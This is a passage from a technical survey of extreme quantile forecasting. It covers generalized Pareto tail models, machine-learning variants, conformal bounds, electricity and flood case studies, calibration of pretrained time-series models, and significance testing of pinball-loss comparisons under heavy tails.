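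Chen and Zhou build the constant shape into their model by assuming that, far enough into the tail, the exceedance probability for predictors x is a fixed multiple c(x) of the overall exceedance probability. In the shop example, the overall probability of exceeding a high value y is 4.5 × y^(-3), and on market days it is 8 × y^(-3), so the multiple is 1.78 on market days and 0.22 on ordinary days. With a shape of 1/3, multiplying the probability by 1.78 multiplies the quantile by 1.78^(1/3), or 1.21, which raises the pooled quantile of 1,651 units to 2,000 for market days.

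Chen and Zhou estimate c(x) as a positive function of a weighted sum of the predictors. They compare the predictors' values on the k days with the largest outcomes to their values on all days. A penalty on the size of the weights allows the method to use more predictors than there are large outcomes, provided that few of the predictors matter.

Gnecco and colleagues limit how much the shape γ varies by adding a penalty of λ(γ - γ0)² to the deviance, where γ0 is usually the shape fitted to all excesses together. A large λ forces a constant shape, and λ = 0 lets it vary freely.

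A constant shape is sometimes wrong. Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, forecast extreme daily rainfall in the Netherlands from weather model output and found that the estimated shape changed with the season. With a single shape, their model would understate the far quantiles in the season with the heaviest tail and overstate them in the others. Penalizing departures from a constant shape is a reasonable default when there are a few hundred excesses, because the shape can still vary when the evidence is strong.

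### Forests, boosting and neural networks

Earlier models made the GPD parameters linear functions of the predictors or sums of smooth curves. For heavy tails, *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions* (Yoshida, 2019) fits a smooth curve to a high quantile that still has many observations above it, then extrapolates with Weissman's formula. This estimate is approximately normal in large samples even at quantile levels where a direct estimate is not. The proof requires a finite variance, so it does not cover tails with an index below 2.

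More recent methods replace the linear functions with machine learning. For each new set of predictors, the extremal random forest of Gnecco and colleagues fits a GPD to all past excesses, weighting each past day as a quantile forest would. Unlike an ordinary quantile forest, it can forecast beyond the largest outcome in its training data.

Gnecco and colleagues grow the trees with the pinball loss at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In their main example, the outcome has the same mean everywhere, but its spread doubles when the first of 40 predictors is positive. Splitting on that predictor would not help a forest predict the mean. Their proof that the estimates converge to the true parameters assumes that the excesses follow a GPD exactly and that the threshold is known, so it does not cover the approximation error in the threshold table.

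Velthoen and colleagues use gradient boosting, starting from one scale and one shape for all excesses. At each step, their algorithm draws a random subset of the excesses and computes the derivatives of each one's deviance with respect to the scale and the shape. It fits one small tree to each set of derivatives and adds shrunken versions of both trees to the model. Since the scale and the shape have separate trees, a forecaster can make the shape trees simpler. Velthoen (2022), in *Statistical post processing of extreme weather forecasts*, also describes a smoother alternative for rainfall, which fits the threshold by local linear quantile regression and the tail with an adjusted Hill estimator.

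Pasche and Engelke's neural network outputs the shape γ and the product σ(1+γ), where σ is the scale. Estimates of σ and γ tend to err in opposite directions, because a larger scale and a smaller shape can fit the same excesses about equally well. Errors in the product are nearly unrelated to errors in the shape, which made training more stable. The network also receives the day's forecast threshold, which improved its accuracy in simulations. For time series, a recurrent version takes a window of past days as input.

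Pasche and Engelke also suggest limiting the shape to values between -0.5 and 0.7. This prevents wild estimates early in training and covers most applications, but a network with this limit cannot represent a Cauchy outcome, whose shape is 1.

All three methods have settings that must be chosen, such as the size of the trees or the strength of a penalty. Their designers agree that the pinball loss at the target level is a poor guide for this, because few test observations exceed the target quantile. With five-fold cross-validation on 2,000 days, each test set has 400 days and, on average, 0.4 exceedances of the 99.9% quantile. The designers instead use the GPD deviance, which is computed from about 20 excesses in each test set at τ0 = 0.95. It measures how well the GPD fits the excesses, which is only a proxy for accuracy at the target level.

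### Block maxima

A forecaster can model the largest outcome in each block of time, such as a month or a year, instead of all outcomes above a threshold. As blocks get longer, the distribution of their rescaled maxima approaches the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), with P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(-(1 + γ(z-μ)/σ)^(-1/γ)). The GEV has the same shape γ as the GPD, its own scale σ and a location μ. If the m days in a block are independent, the τ-quantile of a single day is the τ^m-quantile of the block's maximum. For blocks of 30 days, the daily 99.9% quantile is the 97% quantile of the maximum.

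In *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025), Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues fit the GEV with forest weights. They recommend block maxima when the records contain only maxima, such as annual peak river flows, or when days within a block depend on each other. Longer blocks reduce bias but leave fewer maxima, which is the same compromise as in choosing the threshold. The shop's 2,000 days contain only 66 blocks of 30 days, and a block with three exceptional days contributes only the largest. In *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026), Vidagbandji and colleagues added a penalty to stabilise the fit in small samples. They proved that the unpenalised estimates converge in *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026).

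Block maxima don't work well with daily predictors. Vidagbandji and colleagues give each maximum the predictors of the day on which it occurred and treat it as the largest of m days that all had those predictors. This is correct only if the predictors don't change within a block. In the shop example, the highest day in a block of 30 is a market day eight times out of nine. But the size of the maximum is distributed almost identically on market days and ordinary days, because the two demand densities are proportional above 200 units. A GEV fitted to these maxima would therefore give both kinds of day the same 99.9% quantile. Block maxima are better suited to predictors that change slowly, such as the season or the average temperature of the year.

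### Volatility first, then the tail

Financial returns are volatile in some periods and calm in others, so Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey model the volatility before fitting a GPD in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (2000). They use a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance is a constant plus a multiple of today's squared surprise and a multiple of today's variance. They divide each past surprise by the volatility forecast for that day to get standardised residuals, then fit a GPD to the largest of these to estimate the extreme quantiles of the residuals. The forecast quantile of tomorrow's return is the expected return plus tomorrow's volatility times the residual quantile.

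If the 99% quantile of the standardised losses is 2.8 and the expected return is zero, the 99% quantile of tomorrow's loss is 2.8% when forecast volatility is 1% and 8.4% when it is 3%. The quantile of the standardised losses changes slowly, while the volatility forecast adapts within days.

Filtering also reduces the clustering of extremes. Large losses in a crisis are divided by the high volatility of that period, so few of them may remain extreme. This brings the residuals closer to the independent observations that the GPD fit assumes. The residuals also usually have a lighter tail than the raw returns, because time-varying volatility itself produces heavy tails.

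The method relies on the volatility model to capture how the predictors affect the tail. When volatility rises, all quantiles of the surprise scale by the same factor, and the shape stays constant. If a predictor makes crashes more likely without raising ordinary volatility, the forecast does not reflect the added risk.

### Curves through a few fitted quantiles

Some forecasters extend the tail from the fitted quantiles, without going back to the individual outcomes. Economists do this for growth-at-risk, a low quantile of future economic growth. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, fit the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles of US growth by quantile regression on current growth and financial conditions. For each date they then choose the skewed t distribution whose quantiles are closest to those four. This gives a complete distribution, with parameters for location,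 scale, skewness and tail heaviness.

Central banks use conditional quantiles in a similar way. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chart from the December 2018 Tealbook, the briefing that Federal Reserve staff prepare before policy meetings. The chart gives quantiles of the error in the staff's forecast of growth four quarters ahead, conditional on indicators such as financial strain. The 5% quantile was -1.7 percentage points, the 15% quantile -1.1, the median 0.1, the 85% quantile 1.2 and the 95% quantile 1.9.

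Such quantiles are useful for judging skewness and moderate risks but give little information about how heavy the tail is. The 5% and 95% quantiles are each 1.8 points from the median, and the 15% and 85% quantiles are 1.2 and 1.1 points away. The ratio of the outer distance to the inner one averages 1.57 across the two sides, close to the normal distribution's 1.59, but the chart's rounding alone could change it by several percent.

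Small errors at these levels become large ones further into the tail. Suppose the outcome is symmetric and the fitted 75% and 95% quantiles match a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. If the 95% quantile were 11% further from the median, the two quantiles would instead match a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the implied 99.9% quantile would be 65% further from the median. Fifty years of quarterly data have only ten observations above the 95% quantile, so an error of 11% is quite possible.

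A simpler option is to attach an exponential tail to the two outermost quantiles. If these are at the 95% and 99% levels, the forecast at a higher level τ is q(0.99) + β × log(0.01/(1-τ)), where β = (q(0.99) - q(0.95))/log 5 makes the curve pass through both. This suits a model like Chronos-2, whose highest level is 0.99, because the model doesn't need refitting. For the Pareto outcome, β is 1.20 and the 99.9% forecast is 7.4 instead of the true 10.0, so outcomes exceed it 2.5 times in a thousand rather than once.

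A power law through the same two quantiles would be exact for the Pareto outcome. For Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, the power law gives a 99.9% quantile of 11.6, 14% too high, and the exponential tail gives 7.7, 25% too low. An exponential tail is a safe default only for outcomes known to be light-tailed. Any error in the two fitted quantiles carries over to both the power-law and exponential tails.

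### Conformal intervals with a fitted tail

Ordinary conformal calibration needs at least 999 calibration days for a one-sided 99.9% bound. Pasche and colleagues remove this limit by fitting a GPD to the largest calibration scores, such as the outcome minus the fitted quantile, and using the GPD's quantile formula to get a finite correction at any level. The quantile forecast also needs a tail model if the bound is more extreme than its training data can support.

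Using the GPD estimate directly as the correction is risky, because sampling error or a threshold that is too low can make it too small. Pasche and colleagues instead use the upper end of a confidence interval for the score quantile. Suppose the interval contains the true (1-δ1)-quantile of the scores with probability at least 1-δ2. The new day's score is independent of the calibration data and is at or below that quantile with probability 1-δ1, so the bound holds with probability at least (1-δ1)(1-δ2). For a 99.9% bound, the forecaster can set δ1 and δ2 to 0.0005, which means taking the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile.

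This protection makes the bounds much higher. Suppose the shop has 500 calibration days and no predictors, so that the scores are the demands, and it applies Weissman's formula and the Hill estimator to the 50 largest. The true 99.95% quantile is 1,260 units, but a typical upper limit with 99.95% confidence is about 2,900 units, almost three times the true 99.9% quantile of 1,000. The limit would usually be even higher with a GPD, which has another parameter to estimate.

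Pasche and colleagues find that, among confidence intervals for an extreme quantile, profile likelihood intervals usually have the highest upper limit and best reflect the asymmetric uncertainty. These intervals contain all the quantile values that fit the scores almost as well as the best one, but computing them can fail numerically in small samples. Bootstrap limits are sometimes too low, and intervals based on the normal approximation are unrealistically symmetric.

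The coverage guarantee now depends on the confidence interval being valid, and therefore on the GPD describing the scores well above the chosen threshold.

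## How separate tail models perform against direct quantile regression

When a forecaster has a few years of data from one source, separate tail models have usually done better than direct quantile regression beyond about the 1% and 99% levels. Closer to the centre, the two approaches perform similarly. Some large pretrained models, however, learn the 1% and 99% quantiles directly from very large collections of series and cover about the right share of outcomes without a tail model. Few studies compare the approaches directly, and the best ones concern electricity.

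### Net electricity load in Britain

Browell and Fasiolo (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, forecast net load, which is electricity consumption minus the output of the wind farms, solar panels and small power plants on local networks. They developed their models on half-hourly data for 14 British regions from 2014 to 2017, then tested them on 2018, forecasting each half-hour of the following day.

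Browell and Fasiolo predicted the mean with an additive model based on the calendar and the weather forecast, then applied linear quantile regression to its errors to get the quantiles. They compared three versions for the extreme levels. The direct version used quantile regression out to the 0.05% and 99.95% levels. The other two used it only out to the 2.5% and 97.5% levels (5% and 95% in four regions), the last levels at which it had been reliable in cross-validation, and attached a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) on each side. The "fixed" tails had a constant scale and shape, while the "varying" tails let the scale depend on forecast wind speed, sunshine and expected load.

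Below the 1% level and above the 99% level, direct quantile regression was miscalibrated in all 14 regions. Both kinds of GPD tail stayed within the range expected of a calibrated forecast, after allowing for correlation between successive half-hours. Direct quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals, but they missed too many outcomes. Of the two GPD versions, the one with varying tails gave narrower intervals, and the difference grew towards the extremes.

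System operators hold reserve power to cover forecast errors. An operator that accepts a shortfall in about four hours a year needs enough reserve to cover the distance from the median forecast to the 0.05% quantile. At that level, the varying tails reduced the total reserve by 13.9% compared with the fixed tails. The reduction was 24.6% at the 0.01% level but only 3.2% at the 0.25% level. In the upper tail, it was 10.8% at the 99.99% level and 0.8% at the 99.75% level. Depending on the level, the varying tails required more reserve than the fixed tails in 19% to 44% of half-hours, when the weather made load harder to predict. An operator using fixed tails would have been short of reserve at those times.

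This is strong evidence around the 1% level and weaker evidence further out. A test year has 17,520 half-hours, so only about two outcomes per region should fall below a calibrated 0.01% quantile. If the true rate were three times too high, a region would still have four or fewer such outcomes about 40% of the time, even if half-hours were independent, and four would not look unusual for a calibrated forecast. The largest saving in reserve is therefore at the level where there is the least evidence about whether the reserve is sufficient. The 14 regions also share much of their weather, so they are not 14 independent tests.

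Direct quantile regression failed somewhat earlier than its sample size would suggest. The four development years contain about 70,000 half-hours, so about 700 outcomes lie beyond the 1% level. The regression has roughly a dozen coefficients, which leaves nearly 60 exceedances for each, well above the 15 to 30 that usually make the normal approximation adequate. Two features of the data probably explain the failure. A bad load forecast tends to stay bad for hours, so the 700 exceedances may come from far fewer separate episodes. Solar capacity on local networks also grew from 3 to 13 gigawatts over the five years, so the extremes of 2014 may be a poor guide to those of 2018.

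### Wind power

Dantas and Browell (2025) also used GPD tails in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, but their study does not show whether the tails helped. They forecast the output of 73 British wind farms from six hours to about a week ahead. Three of their four reference methods attached GPD tails beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles, but the study included no versions of those three methods without the tails.

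The score was the CRPS, which even a poor tail forecast would barely change. Wind power is also a mild case because a farm cannot produce more than its capacity, so the GPD only describes the upper tail between the 95% quantile and that limit.

Dantas and Browell's study is more informative about predictors than about tail models. Their method has no GPD tails. It converts each of 50 weather forecasts, which have slightly different initial conditions, into a normal distribution of power output. It then mixes these distributions and corrects the mixture for miscalibration. They compared it with boosted-tree quantile regression that had GPD tails but used a single weather forecast. Given the same weather variables, the two performed about equally on the first day, and the new method was better from the second day onwards.

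The new method also beat the best reference method on the first day when the 50 weather forecasts disagreed most. A single weather forecast does not show which days are unusually uncertain, and a tail with constant parameters cannot add that information. The advantage depended on equal inputs, since the single-forecast method was better up to a day ahead when it had more detailed weather data.

### Faults on electricity networks

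In *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026) forecast the daily number of faults in districts of Scottish Power Energy Networks, a British electricity network operator. They used additive quantile regression up to a threshold and a discrete GPD above it. The discrete GPD gives each whole number the probability that an ordinary GPD assigns to the interval from that number to the next. Its scale depends on the weather, and its shape is constant.

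The first test of the method used simulated data, where the true quantiles are known. The simulated counts followed one distribution up to about the 90% quantile and a discrete generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) beyond it. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated quantiles, averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets, for a GPD shape parameter of 0.3.

| Quantile level | Average true quantile | Error with a GPD tail | Error of quantile regression alone | Error of one distribution for all counts |
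|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 21.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| 0.999 | 38.8 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 25.1 |
| 0.9999 | 73.3 | 12.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

The tail model makes almost no difference at the 95% level but reduces the error by about two-thirds at the 99.9% level. The last column shows the errors of a single parametric distribution fitted to all the counts. It was the most accurate method in the centre, with an error of 1.0 at the median compared with 1.5 for quantile regression, but it was much worse in the tail.

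The simulation favours the tail model because the data had a GPD tail and Maia and colleagues set the threshold at the correct level. When they moved the threshold by up to five percentage points, the errors at the 95% and 99% levels hardly changed. At the 99.9% and 99.99% levels, a threshold that was too high raised the error sharply because it left too few excesses.

Part of the gap may also come from the version of quantile regression used. With a shape of zero, the true 99.99% quantile averaged 30, and quantile regression alone had an error of 60. Ordinary sample quantiles cannot overshoot like that because they never exceed the largest observation. But Maia and colleagues used a smoothed pinball loss, which can push an extreme estimate well beyond the data, by a distance that depends on the amount of smoothing. Other software might do better at these levels, although it would still have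 very few exceedances to work with.

The gains on real data were smaller. Maia and colleagues used records from 2010 to 2024 for ten districts and left out one year at a time for testing. The network's operators label each day green, amber or red according to the number of faults. One measure of forecast quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For red days, this is the chance that a randomly chosen red day received a higher forecast probability of being red than a randomly chosen day that was not red. Averaged over the three colours, the AUC was higher with the tail model in nine of the ten districts, and the average change across all ten was 0.023. The largest gain was in Merseyside, from 0.637 to 0.704. In Mid Cheshire, the AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.821.

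The AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the days, so it does not measure calibration. The Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probabilities, does reflect calibration, and it also improved for most districts and colours. Both sets of results probably make the tail model look slightly better than it is, because Maia and colleagues used the same cross-validated scores to choose each district's threshold and tail predictors. Engineers have used the forecasts in a trial since October 2024 and found them accurate enough to inform decisions, but the trial did not compare them with forecasts from quantile regression alone.

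### River floods

The day before the river Aare passed its 100-year level in the flood of August 2005, Pasche and Engelke's model forecast a 2.5% chance that it would. The warning is impressive, but it is weak evidence for tail models, because a 2.5% chance makes the 100-year level that day's 97.5% quantile, which is not especially extreme for quantile regression. The difficulty was forecasting such a large flow, since the expected number of days above the 100-year level in the 29 training years was only 0.3. A quantile forest could not have given the warning unless its training data contained such a flow. A linear model or a neural network trained with the pinball loss could, in principle, have given it.

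One flood is also not enough to tell whether a 2.5% forecast was calibrated. In Pasche and Engelke's simulation, a tail model removed the bias of sample quantiles above the 99.9% level. That comparison is cleaner, but it included no predictors.

### Pretrained time-series models

The pretrained model t0-alpha, from Meyer and colleagues, outputs quantiles at only five levels, from 10% to 90%. For more extreme levels, the released software returns the nearest of the five, so a user who requests the 99% quantile gets the 90% quantile. On the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the value returned for the 1% quantile, and 10.7% were above the value returned for the 99% quantile.

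Meyer and colleagues then added exponential tails through the two outermost quantiles on each side, without retraining the model. The shares of outcomes below the 1% quantile and above the 99% quantile both fell to 1.6%. At the 5% and 95% levels, coverage was 5.4% and 94.8%. The pinball loss fell from 0.110 to 0.064 at the 1% level and from 0.164 to 0.088 at the 99% level.

Even a crude tail is much better than none, but an exponential tail can put the 99% quantile too low or too high. For the Pareto outcome, an exponential tail through the true 75% and 90% quantiles gives a 99% quantile of 3.6 instead of 4.6, and outcomes exceed it 2.2% of the time. For a normal outcome, the 99% forecast is too high, and outcomes exceed it only 0.25% of the time. Pooled coverage of 98.4% at the 99% level could therefore combine heavy-tailed series with too many exceedances and light-tailed series with too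 few.

Chronos-2 was trained on quantile levels that include 0.01 and 0.99, so it provides a test of direct quantile forecasts. Meyer and colleagues compared it with t0-alpha and two other pretrained models, TiRex and Toto, on 12 of the GIFT-Eval tasks. TiRex outputs the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and its software returns the 0.1 or 0.9 quantile when a more extreme one is requested. Toto forecasts a mixture of Student's t distributions and estimates quantiles from 256 random draws. The table shows the share of outcomes below each requested quantile and the share between the 10% and 90% quantiles.

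| Model | 1% quantile | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | 10–90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecast | 1% | 5% | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| t0-alpha, nearest level | 9.1% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 0.8% | 3.8% | 93.7% | 97.6% | 79.8% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.9% | 7.2% | 94.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TiRex | 9.9% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| Toto | 1.3% | 4.8% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 78.3% |

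Chronos-2, which has no separate tail model, was the closest to nominal coverage at the 1%, 95% and 99% levels. It had the worst coverage in the centre, where its 10–90% band was too narrow and 15.8% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. A model that learns each level separately can therefore have good coverage in the far tail without good coverage nearer the centre.

Coverage and loss also rank the models differently here. At the 1% level, t0-alpha with exponential tails had a pinball loss of 0.048, compared with 0.071 to 0.072 for the other three models. Chronos-2's coverage at that level was almost perfect, but its average loss was about 50% higher than t0-alpha's. Its 1% quantiles may have been too high for some series and too low for others, or just less informative. With only 12 tasks, neither approach is clearly ahead. Meyer and colleagues' successor model, t0-beta, outputs 21 quantile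 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, so its developers have also moved to learning the tail quantiles directly.

Other calibration studies of pretrained models look mostly at quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, but they help to explain results at more extreme levels. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained new output layers for each of five pretrained models. Layers that produced quantiles, a Student's t distribution or a mixture of distributions were about equally well calibrated. Layers that produced a normal distribution were worse calibrated, with intervals that were too wide.

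Heavy tails would have this effect. If outcomes follow Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, a normal forecast with the same variance has an 80% interval that contains 89% of outcomes, because rare large values inflate the variance. But its 99.9% quantile is much too low, at 5.4 instead of 10.2. A forecaster who checked only the 80% interval would conclude that the forecast was too cautious.

Errors in the central quantiles matter more when a tail model starts from one of them. A tail model multiplies its probabilities by 1-τ0, the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold. If outcomes exceed the forecast 90% quantile 13% of the time instead of 10%, they will also exceed every higher quantile 30% too often, even if the model describes the excesses perfectly. Meyer and colleagues report a test on hourly Texas electricity prices from 2024 to 2026 in which the two t0 models' 80% intervals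 contained only 74% to 75% of prices and missed the extreme spikes. Tails attached to those intervals would start from inaccurate thresholds.

The error can be much larger for particular kinds of forecast. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 datasets and grouped the outcomes by the value of the forecast quantile. When one version of Chronos, an older relative of Chronos-2, predicted congestion on Seattle roads, 29% of traffic speeds were above its 90% quantile. The model looked well calibrated on average across all its forecasts for those roads. A tail model that starts at that quantile would understate every tail probability by a factor of nearly three when congestion is predicted.

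Recalibration on past forecasts can correct the average error. On another set of Seattle traffic data, the 90% intervals of Chronos-2 contained 77% of outcomes, and recalibration raised this to 91%. The method relabels the model's quantiles, for example by using its 98% quantile as the new 95% quantile, so it cannot produce values outside the range of those quantiles. If a model's highest quantile is the 99% quantile and outcomes exceed it 1.6% of the time, the corrected 99% quantile lies above that range, and the forecaster needs a tail model to estimate it.

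### Data, level, threshold and change over time

How far a quantile lies in the tail matters most when data are limited. With 2,000 days of the Pareto outcome, a GPD lowers the relative standard error of the 99% quantile only from 7.5% to about 6%, but direct estimation of the 99.99% quantile is useless. The simulated fault counts show the same pattern.

With enough data, direct estimation is more accurate because it does not assume a particular form for the tail. Suppose a forecaster has two million outcomes from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. About 2,000 of them exceed the 99.9% quantile, and the direct estimate of that quantile has a relative standard error below 1%. Weissman's formula, applied from the 95% threshold, still gives an estimate 14% too high because more data do not reduce its bias.

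Pretrained models can have many training values above the 99% level. The real series in t0-alpha's training data contain 24.9 billion target values, so about 249 million should lie above their 99% quantiles. These exceedances come from many series, however, and a new series may have a heavier tail than most of them. None of the models that output quantiles directly goes beyond the 99% level, so a forecaster who wants a 99.9% quantile from one of them still has to extrapolate.

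The studies of British electricity both chose their thresholds by out-of-sample performance, but the levels were very different. Browell and Fasiolo used 97.5% in most regions, which leaves about 1,750 excesses from about 70,000 half-hours of net-load data. Maia and colleagues used levels between 75% and 90%, which leave between 510 and 1,280 excesses from about 5,100 days of fault records. A 97.5% threshold would have left only about 130 excesses in the fault data.

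Both approaches become less accurate if the distribution changes after the model is fitted. If every outcome becomes 20% larger than the forecaster assumed, a Pareto outcome exceeds the old 99.9% quantile 1.7 times as often as intended, while a normal outcome with mean zero exceeds its old quantile five times as often because its tail falls more steeply.

Such changes are common in practice. In the study of 14 pretrained models, recalibration on a random sample of forecast periods reduced the average calibration error by 67%, but recalibration on the earliest periods reduced the error in later periods by only 37%. A forecaster could expect the 67% reduction if nothing changed over time, but the 37% reduction is closer to real use.

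When the distribution changes over time, a tail model can have an advantage because it lets the forecaster discard old data. On average, only 0.5 outcomes in the most recent 500 days will exceed the 99.9% quantile, which is too few to estimate it directly. A 90% threshold leaves 50 excesses, which is enough for a rough estimate of the scale, especially if the forecaster takes the shape from a longer record. Using the longer record works only if the shape is more stable than the scale. That is often a reasonable assumption, but the 50 recent excesses are too few to check it.

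## Comparing forecasts by average pinball loss when outcomes are heavy-tailed

Forecasters usually rank quantile forecasts by their average pinball loss over the same set of outcomes. Heavy tails make each average noisy, because a few enormous outcomes can account for much of it. The difference between two averages is much less noisy, since an enormous outcome adds almost the same amount to both. But at extreme quantile levels, distinguishing two reasonable forecasts still takes thousands of outcomes, and the usual significance test can fail when the forecasts vary widely from day to day.

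### Why one huge outcome barely affects the difference

Forecasters can compare two quantile forecasts by average pinball loss even when the outcome has an infinite mean, because the distance between the forecasts limits the difference between their losses. For forecasts a and b of the τ-quantile, the losses differ by τ × |a-b| when the outcome is above both forecasts and by (1-τ) × |a-b| when it is below both. The difference is never larger than max(τ, 1-τ) × |a-b|. With squared error, the difference is (b-a)(2y-a-b), whose size grows without limit as the outcome y grows.

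Suppose one forecaster gives the shop the correct 99% quantile, 464 units, and a rival gives 557 units, 20% too high. On the 99% of days when demand is at most 464, the rival's loss is 0.9 units higher. On the 0.58% of days when demand is above 557, the rival's loss is 92 units lower. The correct forecast's loss averages 5.46 units a day and the rival's averages 5.68, only 4% more.

The highest demand over 5,000 days is typically about 1,930 units. On that day, the correct forecast's loss is about 1,450 units, which is 5% of its total for the period and more than the 1,100 units that the 20% error adds over all 5,000 days. The comparison would be worthless if only one forecaster had been scored on that day, but both were, so the day changes the difference between their totals by only 92 units.

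After 5,000 independent days, the average loss of the correct forecast has a standard error of about 12%, three times the gap the comparison is meant to detect. When both forecasts are scored on those same days, the standard error of the difference between their average losses is only 2% of the average loss. If they were scored on separate periods, each would need more than 300,000 days to give the same precision.

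### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of such differences in 1995. For each date, the forecaster subtracts the second forecast's loss from the first's. The test statistic is the average of these gaps divided by its standard error. The test rejects the hypothesis of equal expected loss at the 5% significance level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below -1.96. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains that the test requires the gaps to be stationary and only weakly dependent over time, and their average to follow a central limit theorem with a finite variance.

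The standard error has to allow for correlation between the gaps. For example, week-ahead forecasts made on consecutive days are affected by most of the same unexpected events. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that the errors of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead are correlated over at most k-1 steps, so one estimator includes only those correlations. Another includes correlations over more steps, up to the fourth root of the number of outcomes, and tends to give larger standard errors and more cautious conclusions.

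In the shop example, the daily gap has a mean of 0.22 units and a standard deviation of 7.7 units, 35 times as large. With n independent days, the expected statistic is about √n/35, which reaches 2 after about 4,900 days, or more than 13 years. With that many days, the test would detect the error only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 9,700 days.

The table gives the same calculation for other quantile levels, always for a forecast that is 20% too high.

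| Quantile level | Increase in expected loss | Days for an expected statistic of 2 | Expected days above the true quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 460 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 5.0% | 950 | 48 |
| 0.99 | 4.0% | 4,900 | 49 |
| 0.999 | 3.5% | 50,000 | 50 |

The comparison needs about 50 exceedances of the true quantile at every level. A forecast that is 20% too low is somewhat easier to detect. At the 99% level, it raises the expected loss by 6.9%, and about 3,000 days of data are enough to detect it.

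A heavier tail makes a given percentage error harder to detect. With a tail index of 1.5, raising the forecast of the 99% quantile by 20% reduces the exceedance rate from 1% to only 0.76%, compared with 0.58% when the index is 3. Detecting the error therefore takes about 20,000 days of data instead of 4,900. The test remains valid even though the outcome has infinite variance, because the difference in loss between two fixed forecasts has finite variance.

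In the S&P index futures example of Dimitriadis and Puke, the intraday model had a significantly lower average loss than historical simulation. But its loss of 4.02 was not significantly different from the 4.09 of a GARCH model that used only daily returns. A gap of less than 2% over about 3,500 trading days is too small to show which model is better.

### Short test periods and forecasts that are too low

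The calculation of days needed treats the test statistic as approximately normal, which is a poor approximation with few exceedances. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, simulated daily returns from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and compared the true 1% quantile with the one implied by a normal distribution of the same variance. For a $1 million portfolio, the true quantile is a loss of $26,147, while the normal distribution gives $22,995.

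The Diebold-Mariano test was significant in favor of the true quantile in 1% of simulated samples of 251 days, 5% of samples of 1,000 days and 15% of samples of 2,500 days. With 251 days, it was significant in favor of the wrong forecast in 4% of samples, so a significant result was more likely to be wrong than right.

On every day when the loss stays within both forecasts, the less cautious normal forecast has a slightly lower pinball loss. The true quantile can have the lower pinball loss only on the roughly 1.5% of days when the loss exceeds the normal forecast, which is fewer than four days in a typical year. If a year contains one such day or none, nearly all the daily differences in pinball loss are identical. Their estimated standard error is then tiny, and the test may favor the forecast that understates the risk with high confidence.

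This asymmetry matters to a regulator. Bauer also simulated a bank that understates its risk by reporting its 2.5% quantile as its 1% quantile. The test detected this in 5% of one-year samples, 37% of 1,000-day samples and 81% of 2,500-day samples. When the bank instead overstated its risk by reporting its 0.5% quantile, the test detected it in 14% of one-year samples.

Power was much higher at the 10% level, where the test favored the true quantile over the normal one in 77% of samples of 2,500 days. Part of the improvement comes from the larger number of exceedances, and part from the larger error in the normal forecast, whose magnitude is about 18% too large at the 10% level and about 12% too small at the 1% level.

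### When the forecasts themselves are heavy-tailed

The distance between two forecasts limits the gap between their pinball losses, so the gap can be very large when the forecasts are far apart. Volatility models forecast a quantile as a constant times the day's forecast volatility σ. Two forecasts with the same σ but different constants differ by an amount proportional to σ, which has a heavy tail in GARCH models.

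Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, proved that the Diebold-Mariano test statistic does not approach a normal distribution as the number of outcomes grows if the loss gaps have a tail index between 1 and 2, and therefore infinite variance. They then simulated gaps with a true mean of zero, for which a 5% test should reject in 5% of samples.

When large positive and large negative gaps were equally common, the test rejected in 3% to 8% of samples. When nine-tenths of the extreme gaps had the same sign, it rejected in about 17% of samples at a tail index of 1.5, 35% at 1.3 and 71% at 1.1. The rates were almost the same with 1,000 observations as with 100,000. When the extreme gaps mostly share a sign, a few huge gaps in one direction balance many small ones in the other. Most samples contain too few of the huge gaps, so the average gap is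 shifted toward the sign of the small ones and its standard error is too small.

Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling instead. The forecaster recomputes the statistic on many shorter stretches of consecutive dates and takes the critical values from the results, without needing to know the tail index. At a tail index of 1.5, this reduced the false rejection rate to 8% with 1,000 observations and 5% with 100,000. Subsampling was still unreliable at 1.1, where the mean of the gaps is barely finite, with false rejection rates of 50% and 15%.

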